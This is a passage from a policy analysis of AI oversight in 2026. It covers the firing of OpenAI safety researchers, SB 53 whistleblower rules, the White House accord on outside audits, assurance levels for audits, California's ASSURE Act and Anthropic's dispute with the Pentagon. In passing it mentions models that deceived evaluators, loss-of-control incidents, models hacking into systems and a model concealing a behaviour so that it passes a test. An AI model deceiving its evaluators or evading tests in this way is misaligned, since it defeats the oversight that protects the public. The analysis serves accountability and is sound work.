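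Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that it dismissed him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still developing its policies as the work went on, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood at the time.

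Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The executive had given her access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. According to the letter, she also opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

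All three deny leaking information for a 1 September article in The Information about OpenAI designs that were supposedly harder to monitor. They also mention a rumour that they had shared a board-level memo, and say OpenAI never raised that accusation with them.

OpenAI has not publicly identified the policies it says they broke, the information involved or the people who received it. It also has not said what it objected to in Korbak's dealings with METR. An employer may have legal reasons to say little about former staff, but outsiders can't test OpenAI's account without these details.

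Balesni acknowledges sharing edited documents, and Wang acknowledges opening the email, but the two accounts differ on whether any rule forbade these actions. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the letter appeals to norms that were still taking shape. A dated copy of the policy on outside evaluators would help settle Korbak's case, and OpenAI could probably publish one without revealing a secret.

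Balesni's explanation of the motive is harder to establish. The reason Wang says she heard is unrelated to safety advocacy, though it could be a pretext. OpenAI had also tolerated much open disagreement, since 394 of its employees had signed a petition on pacing AI development. But OpenAI has had a similar dispute before. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom it dismissed in 2024, has said that the company cited a document he had shared with outside researchers.

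### Why disclosure rules depend on employees

At the end of September, California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed two researchers who had inside knowledge of its own investigation. Nothing public suggests that the subpoena caused the dismissals, but the state has an obvious reason to interview both researchers.

Officials cannot request a document they do not know exists. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, lawmakers complained to OpenAI that it had failed to detect the incident for several days and had not released the relevant logs. The evidence of deception that METR and Redwood Research reported in August became public because the company let outsiders examine its records, and someone had to help them understand the records.

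An employee who fears dismissal can answer every question accurately but volunteer nothing, so the evaluator may never learn that there was a better question to ask. Korbak and colleagues say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have a stake in that claim, and nobody has measured the effect, but an unexplained dismissal very likely has some influence on people doing the same job.

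### Whom SB 53 protects

California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. Because SB 53 makes safety frameworks binding, this protection now covers any employee of Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier sections, who reports a breach of its framework. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, considers this expansion the act's main success for whistleblowers.

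SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger that isn't illegal. The California Legislature's text defines these "covered employees" as people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. A developer may not retaliate against them or use a contract or policy to prevent such a report.

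It is unclear how many people the whistleblower chapter covers. Its definition of critical safety incidents includes theft of a model's weights that causes loss of property. LawAI points out that a broad reading could therefore cover anyone working on information security. A narrow reading would cover only members of the safety team, and a court may have to decide which is correct.

The danger must also be large enough to count as a catastrophic risk under the act. A Larkfield engineer who expects an uncontrolled model to kill 49 people would not meet that threshold. Engineers can rarely estimate the consequences of a new kind of failure that precisely, but the "reasonable cause" standard helps because they need not turn out to be right.

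The act requires large developers to provide an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee who made the report monthly and its officers and directors quarterly, except those accused in the report. Luskin (2025), who otherwise criticises the act's protections, credits it for requiring a secure channel and for making companies post employees' rights in the workplace. But LawAI warns that companies can probably work out who sent a report, and the act does not expressly bar them from trying.

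An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Suppose Larkfield dismisses an engineer two weeks after she warns the attorney general about a dangerous model. She must show that her warning was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal. Larkfield must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. The court can grant temporary relief before the trial, and must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when deciding whether to grant it. If she wins, the court can make Larkfield pay her legal fees.

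These rules favour the employee and matter much more than the state's penalty for retaliation, which is at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.0005 per cent of Larkfield's $2 billion revenue.

### The amendments of September 2025

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The San Francisco Public Press reported that amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed the protection to employees in safety roles. The California State Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns. Senator Wiener later said he could not recall the details.

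The expert group Newsom convened had recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees. Contractors often outnumber employees at AI companies, and they do important safety work such as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The amendment that leaves them out is the most damaging because it denies protection to people whose job is to find the dangers.

Some of the criticism goes too far. The act does not require harm to have occurred before an employee reports a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53, although the Public Press describes protection as generally available only after harm, except when an employee predicts a catastrophe. The act mentions death and injury in its definition of a critical safety incident, which helps determine which jobs make someone a covered employee. Staff outside the safety team also keep their right to report breaches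 of the law.

AI whistleblowers in New York rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that the law also covers contractors and that significant harm to even one person can meet this standard. An AI worker in New York may therefore be better protected than one in California, despite California's specialised clauses.

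### Would the clauses cover the dismissals?

Korbak and Balesni were probably covered employees, since both investigated a major incident and studied how to monitor dangerous models. Wang's work on safety cases gives her a good argument that she was covered too. Their difficulty is showing that the protection extends to what they disclosed and the people they told.

METR is a private non-profit, so it is neither a federal authority nor part of OpenAI's chain of command. Even if Korbak gave METR information about a catastrophic danger, SB 53 would not protect that conversation. The law would protect him if he had taken the same information to the attorney general with reasonable cause for concern and OpenAI had dismissed him partly for doing so. The letter mentions no such report.

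Balesni's documents for people at other companies have the same problem, but his conversations with board members and executives might qualify. He would need reasonable cause to believe that making models harder to monitor posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that OpenAI was breaking its framework. He would then have to show that those warnings contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI could reply that it fired him for sharing documents outside the company, but it would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him for that alone.

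Opening an email is not a disclosure, and Wang's report about her access concerned an IT failure. She would have a claim under the act only if she had separately raised a qualifying danger or violation and OpenAI had used the email as an excuse to dismiss her.

On the public facts, the act probably does little for any of the three dismissed employees. It also gives evaluation providers no protection from retaliation, so it would not help an evaluator who lost work after warning the state.

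### Protection in Europe and in Congress

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects more people than California's law. It covers contractors, board members and former staff, and LawAI notes that it also covers family members, whom California's law does not. In the San Francisco area, spouses often both work in AI, so a threat to one spouse's job can silence the other. In limited cases, such as imminent danger to the public, the directive also protects people who go to the press.

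Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to reports of breaches of that Act. A danger that breaks no rule might fall outside it. However, developers of the most capable models have a general duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk, so ignoring a serious danger would usually involve a breach. Korbak would still have a problem, because the directive's outside channels lead to public authorities, not private evaluators. An employee working in California would also struggle to use European law against an American employer.

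US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report AI dangers or violations to federal officials, to Congress or within their company. Unlike SB 53, it has no threshold of 50 casualties. It also explicitly covers reports to Congress, which SB 53 may not, because that law protects reports to a "federal authority" without defining the term. The bill will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027 unless it becomes law first. Warren and Trahan had separately asked OpenAI about its whistleblower protections to judge whether federal intervention was necessary.

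### Confidentiality and agreed channels

Employers have good reason to control what staff tell outsiders, because attackers and competitors can use a company's secrets. METR works with Anthropic as well as OpenAI, so a careless disclosure could reach a rival even if everyone meant well. A company that can't trust its safety staff with secrets may also show them less, so fewer people could notice a danger. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, told the Public Press that covering too many people would invite misuse of the protections, and that the bill had to respect the laboratories' trade secrets.

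Companies have sometimes asked for much more than the protection of secrets. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate committee in 2024 that departing staff stood to lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that they had signed it. In June of that year, Saunders and twelve others called for a "right to warn" about AI. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline". A hotline keeps secrets inside the company but is of limited use when the people receiving the complaint are responsible for the problem.

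An agreed channel to an evaluator could serve both interests. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI has since begun to do this. The protocols in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which cover four groups of assessors working inside the company, include sections on discussions with employees and on resolving disputes. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw, provided it has a limit.

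A good channel would let employees speak freely to named evaluators bound by confidentiality, except about a short list of subjects such as personal data and model weights. Employees would not need a manager's approval for each conversation. If a disclosure was disputed, someone outside management would decide whether it broke the rules before anyone was fired for it.

But a company can rewrite its own policy, so employees would also need legal protection. Legislators could expand SB 53's list of permitted recipients to include evaluators engaged by a developer, while still requiring those evaluators to protect trade secrets. Some developers would probably respond by admitting fewer evaluators, since California does not require them to admit any. Large developers have less freedom to do this in Illinois, where they must undergo audits.

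## The White House accord and outside auditors

Illinois requires large developers to undergo audits, but federal review is voluntary. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Officials can use that time to raise concerns privately with the developer or to prepare government systems for the new model. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

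An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). The administration had shelved a previous version after White House officials and companies worried about its effect on innovation. Under voluntary agreements announced in May, several developers were already giving the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, early access to their models. The order formalized that practice but kept it voluntary. EY thinks compulsory approval would probably need an act of Congress, except where the government sets conditions on the AI it buys.

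The order gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, 60 days to decide which models the scheme covers. The NSA knows a great deal about cyberattacks, but it does most of its work in secret. If it keeps the thresholds classified and the testing framework unpublished, outsiders can't tell which models should have been tested or whether a company skipped testing. The scheme is voluntary and relies mainly on companies' concern for their reputations, but a company's reputation won't suffer for skipping a test if nobody knows it was supposed to take it.

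Thirty days is about 21 working days, roughly what the European code suggests for a single evaluation. The access also comes late, since Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier sections, could use a model internally for a year before the 30 days began.

### Four layers and no penalty

After the summer's break-ins, the administration turned from testing models to checking companies. On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

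1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
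4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes its problems.

Publicly traded companies already have much the same structure for their accounts. The resemblance may be deliberate, since Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the administration's AI task force, ran the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020.

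The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both train their own models and run data centres that other developers depend on. No Chinese or European developer signed either.

The accord sets no penalty for companies that break it. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to the accord, it may eventually make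 sense to turn the measures into law. A company that falsely claimed to have passed an audit might still break existing laws against deceptive business practices. California's lawsuit against OpenAI already includes an accusation of deceptive practices over safety claims.

The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies and the task force agreed on some on 3 December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that still calls the accord nonbinding. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to convene the board committee to review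 compliance.

The accord sets no date for finishing an audit, so a company can meet every deadline before an outsider has examined any of its controls. The sequence is also odd, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to check. The board committee will then probably review compliance before the auditor has found anything. These problems would matter little if the companies set a date for the first audit report.

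### What an audit would involve

The accord leaves most of the content of an audit unspecified. The most detailed proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). It defines an audit as a process in which a third party rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep access to non-public information.

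If Larkfield hires an auditor, the two must first agree on the scope. Brundage and colleagues would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour (including loss of control), theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They would also have the auditor examine the whole company. Larkfield might have a well-guarded public chatbot and an internal research agent with much wider permissions, in which case an accurate audit of the chatbot alone could give a false picture of how dangerous the company is. The audit would also mislead if Larkfield loosened a filter the week after the test, or left the servers that store the weights exposed.

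Next, the auditor needs access to several versions of each model, including some without safeguards, to see what could happen if the safeguards failed. It also needs incident reports, notes from the meetings where executives decided to release a model, and interviews with staff who know how those decisions were really made. Records of how Larkfield used its computing power are especially valuable, because a large gap may mean that the company trained a model it has not mentioned.

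Larkfield will worry about its secrets, with good reason if the auditor also works for its competitors. Companies negotiating a merger have the same worry, so they let a small "clean team" read the sensitive documents and keep that team away from commercial decisions. An AI auditor could work in a similar way, on Larkfield's premises or on monitored devices. The auditor also has to keep its tests secret from Larkfield, because if Larkfield can watch them, it can train its next model to pass them.

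The auditor should write down its questions, measures and pass marks before it sees any results, so that it cannot adjust them later to suit a conclusion. It can rerun a sample of Larkfield's evaluations to check whether staff ran them as described, and confirm that the model it tested is the one customers use.

It is harder to decide what auditors should compare the evidence with. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet produced a set of criteria that is detailed enough and generally accepted, and that existing laws offer little help. An auditor might therefore correctly confirm that Larkfield kept a weak promise. Even with better criteria, auditors would not know whether a test can rule out hidden aims in a model, because scientists don't know either.

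The more an auditor has to take on trust, the less confidence the audit deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit. They describe their cost figures for the levels as loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can examine | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system, plus some internal documents about it | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models |
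| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Several systems, samples of training logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, process and decision, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, the chips themselves, unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

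At the first level, a typical conclusion might be that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At the second, the auditor might confirm that the company followed its own release procedure for a particular model. The auditor could say that the company had disclosed all its large training runs only at the third level.

The accord's auditor is supposed to check whether a company's controls work. An AAL-1 audit can't do that because it can't detect gaps between what the company has written down and what its staff do. The accord's third layer therefore needs at least AAL-2, which Brundage and colleagues also recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-year with enough investment, but they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. They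 count METR's earlier review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's current review of Anthropic's four incidents has some features of an AAL-2 audit, including interviews and access to unpublished transcripts, but it covers only part of the company.

A shortage of suitable auditors is a bigger obstacle to outside audits than money. An AAL-2 audit at $1 million would cost Larkfield 0.05 per cent of its yearly revenue. The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is also $1 million. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, and they would all be recruiting from the same small group of people.

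The auditor's final report should state the scope, anything left out and why, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and what Larkfield ought to fix. Larkfield can correct factual errors, and its objections go on the record. If Larkfield withholds records without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about them, as financial auditors may do. The conclusions should lapse once Larkfield changes its models or safeguards enough to undermine them.

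Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board, the relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators. The public would get a standardised summary, which the auditor would certify as fair. This would improve on the European arrangement, in which outsiders cannot find out whether officials were satisfied with a company's safety argument. It would also prevent a company from publishing only the flattering parts of the report.

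Larkfield would still decide when to release the model. An auditor can give a bad opinion or downgrade a certificate, and customers and insurers may react, but the auditor can't stop a launch. Supporters of a halt will reasonably object that a company under enough competitive pressure will go ahead anyway. Giving the auditor a veto would create a different problem, because a private firm that used it could lose the client and be sued. It would be better if the law barred release until the auditor had reported and a public body decided what happens after a bad report.

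### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could fulfil the accord with audits of very different quality. The accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires, or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design Larkfield's controls, agree to examine only a few of them, and then report that they work. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, also calls for rules on auditors. It argues that a credible market protects auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't.

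These critics sell audits. Desai runs Schellman, which offers the accredited AI assurance she recommends, and accreditation rules would bring her firm business and keep some rivals out. Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research. Their interest does little to weaken the complaint about missing definitions, because anyone can check it by reading two pages. There is more reason to be cautious about the remedy, since established firms may favour credentials they already hold.

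The companies that signed the accord will choose and pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues want payment to be independent of the result, but they doubt that this is enough, because an auditor who hopes to be hired again still has a reason to please the client. Independence rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees. An auditor whose only clients were the accord's six signatories, all paying equal fees, would get about 17 per cent of its fees from each. It would need at least seven equal clients to get below 15 per cent and eleven to get below 10, and the United States does not have that many frontier developers. Auditors could take on other kinds of client, or the limit could be higher for AI.

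A better solution is to take the choice of auditor away from the company. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. Measuring pollution is far easier than judging a safety framework, but auditors have the same incentive to please a client. Brundage and colleagues called for progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors, which is also the deadline for the accord's companies to hire theirs.

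Somebody also has to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme overseen by a non-profit body, which would use government-approved standards and could inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's credentials. California's new auditor laws are a start on approving and registering auditors.

Fear of lawsuits may lead auditors to turn down the most dangerous systems, where their work is most useful. An auditor is usually far smaller than the developer it examines, and a developer whose share price fell after an honest but damaging report might sue. Brundage and colleagues suggest a legal safe harbour for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, provided it doesn't create cases where neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm. A sensible law would protect an auditor from a client that dislikes its findings but still let people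 sue if the auditor's careless work hurt them.

### What accountants changed after Enron

Financial auditors have faced these problems for much longer. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits for years. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so in the accord's terms, the same firm supplied both the second and third layers.

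Enron paid its auditor, Andersen, $52 million, which was well under 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue. Brundage and colleagues cite the case as a warning about auditors that get most of their revenue from a few large clients, but it doesn't quite fit, and Andersen would have met a limit of 10 or 15 per cent. Enron was, however, the most important client of Andersen's Houston office, and the partners there had a great deal to lose by upsetting it. So a revenue limit for AI auditors should apply to the team that does the audit as well as to the firm.

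Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board sets standards for auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can punish them. The act also bars auditors from selling many other services, including internal auditing, to companies they audit. A committee of independent directors must hire and oversee the auditor, and the audit firm must replace the partner in charge every five years.

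Companies still pay their auditors, and conflicts of interest remain. There is also still what accountants call an expectations gap, in which many people believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. The gap could easily be wider for AI, where a reader may take "audited" to mean "safe".

The accord shares the corporate structure that Sarbanes–Oxley strengthened, but no public body inspects its auditors. The six companies could copy some of the other reforms without waiting for a law. Their board committees could choose the auditors, refuse any firm that helped design the controls, and publish the terms of the contract. The companies could agree to these reforms at the regular meetings they have already committed to hold to set standards.

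### California's compulsory version

On 7 December 2026, four days after the companies agreed on their deadlines, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would rewrite SB 53 and require outside scrutiny. Lawmakers also introduced SB 27 and SB 11 that day. Those bills would limit or pause some AI development.

The main novelty of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) is the embedded evaluator, whom the state would assign to large frontier developers. This addresses the weakest point of the accord, because a developer could not shop around for a lenient auditor. OpenAI already has outside assessors working inside the company, but under protocols that it wrote itself. Assigned evaluators may come to see things as the developer does, which bank regulators have long worried about with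 some of the examiners they station inside the largest American banks. Regular rotation helps, as it does with audit partners.

AB 1 would also change the threshold for a large developer from more than $500 million in revenue, as in SB 53, to more than $100 million a year in spending on frontier research and development. That could bring in a laboratory with a big research budget and no products, which counts as small under the present law. Brundage and colleagues note that market pressure on such companies is weak, and name Safe Superintelligence as one that does not put deployment first. The new test would presumably also cover Microsoft and Amazon, whether or not they sign the accord.

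Mowshowitz reports that the bill lowers the threshold for a frontier model to 10²⁵ operations, the European figure, and treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Larkfield would have to assess its model for catastrophic risk before using it internally or releasing it, which closes one of the larger gaps in SB 53.

Reportable incidents would also include loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident, instead of 15 days, and one hour if lives were in imminent danger. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, for example to contain an incident or require a company to disclose information about it. It may depend on the final wording whether a worrying evaluation could justify such an order before anything had gone wrong. If it could, California would have both an outsider to find the problem and a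 public authority to act on it, a combination the accord lacks.

The bill is new but already has strong support. The attorney general is a co-sponsor, and the speaker of the Assembly is a co-author. Mowshowitz endorses it on condition that legislators fix its technical faults, and he lists several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who have spoken well of it. The biggest practical difficulty may be recruiting, because California would need enough skilled evaluators to place some in every large developer, probably at salaries that compete with what those developers pay.

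The accord has some advantages over the bill. It took effect at once, it applies wherever the six companies work, and its signatories can revise their methods as the field learns what a good audit is. A detailed mandate passed too early could write immature methods into law and turn audits into box-ticking. Brundage and colleagues take that danger seriously and accept voluntary pressure as a stopgap. They also warn that if only some companies take part, the responsible ones carry the burden while the public remains exposed to risks from the rest. The accord can't solve that problem, because any company may decline to sign or stop complying.

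Congress could overtake both with the Great American AI Act, whose draft contains its own compulsory third-party audits, according to EY. Newsweek notes that the act could conflict with some of California's proposed testing requirements. If it passed as written, federal audits might replace California's, and whether that was an improvement would depend largely on who chose the auditors.

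## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. Four days earlier, a federal appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude the company's Claude models from its systems. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had excluded them after Anthropic refused to permit all lawful uses. California's transparency law does not cover lawful federal activity, and the EU's AI Act excludes military systems. A developer's sales contract is therefore one of the few ways anyone outside the government can limit how the armed forces use a model.

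### From the memorandum to the designations

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), where Judge Rita Lin set out mostly undisputed facts. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The government did not treat these limits as a danger at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

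In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new military platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI strategy that required "any lawful use" terms in every department contract for AI services. In the same subsection, he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism".

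Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers who might compromise sensitive systems. Although that label would imply that Claude was too dangerous to use, he said he might instead obtain it without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

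Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some other agencies. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred any company that did business with the military from doing any with Anthropic. The war on Iran began a day later, when the Pentagon's Maven targeting system was reportedly running on Claude.

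On 2 March, after the announcement, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote the justification for it, a four-page memorandum on the risk Anthropic posed. Hegseth signed formal designations under two statutes on 3 March. Anthropic received notice on 4 March, the same day Michael sent Amodei new draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

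### Why Anthropic refused

Anthropic had different reasons for its two refusals. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. This objection is about current models, so better models and better tests could resolve it, and a contract could specify the test.

Anthropic objected to surveillance mainly on principle. It argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers. No agency has enough analysts to read all of it. A capable model could combine it into a profile of nearly everyone in the country, and a more reliable model would make this problem worse.

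The division has exceptions. Anthropic also had a practical worry about surveillance, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. In a January essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" on both surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism", so he evidently has concerns about autonomous weapons that better engineering would not remove.

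### Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes. According to the law firm Jones Walker, Anthropic challenged the designation under the older statute, Section 3252 of Title 10, in Lin's court in California, along with Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. It challenged the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

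Lin provisionally blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as a law about covert acts, which would not cover a supplier that openly insists on a contract term.

She also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law required. Hegseth had to determine that no less intrusive measure was available and explain his reasoning to Congress, but he only asserted the conclusion. The department's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote it instead.

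Michael warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not, because once the Pentagon or a contractor installs a model, the model does not change, and Anthropic cannot access it or see what users type into it. The government then stopped relying on this claim and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before they approve it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

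She is probably more confident in those tests than the science justifies, because a model that conceals a behaviour can pass a test designed to find it. But the tests have the same weakness for every developer's models, so it is not a reason to exclude Anthropic alone.

Lin's most serious finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Hegseth condemned the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael's memorandum listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin found this hard to reconcile with the government's other argument, that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said, a concern that signing would not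 have removed.

Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no notice and no chance to reply. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from doing any business with the company. Lin rejected one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, since nobody disputed that it could choose another vendor.

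### The appeals court's ruling for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic from the start, declining in April to suspend the second designation while the case continued. According to the case history in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the 25 September majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

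The 2018 act is broader than Section 3252 because it covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that no bad motive is necessary, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic trains each new Claude, and the Pentagon will keep needing new versions, so the company could train the next one to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considers authorised. At the hearing in May, Katsas had remarked that AI three months later would be "totally different", as reported in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). On this reasoning, Anthropic's inability to access the models already installed does not help its case.

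The Pentagon also relied on a conversation in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation. According to Bot Mutiny, press reports in the record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Lin found it undisputed that, before the designations, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

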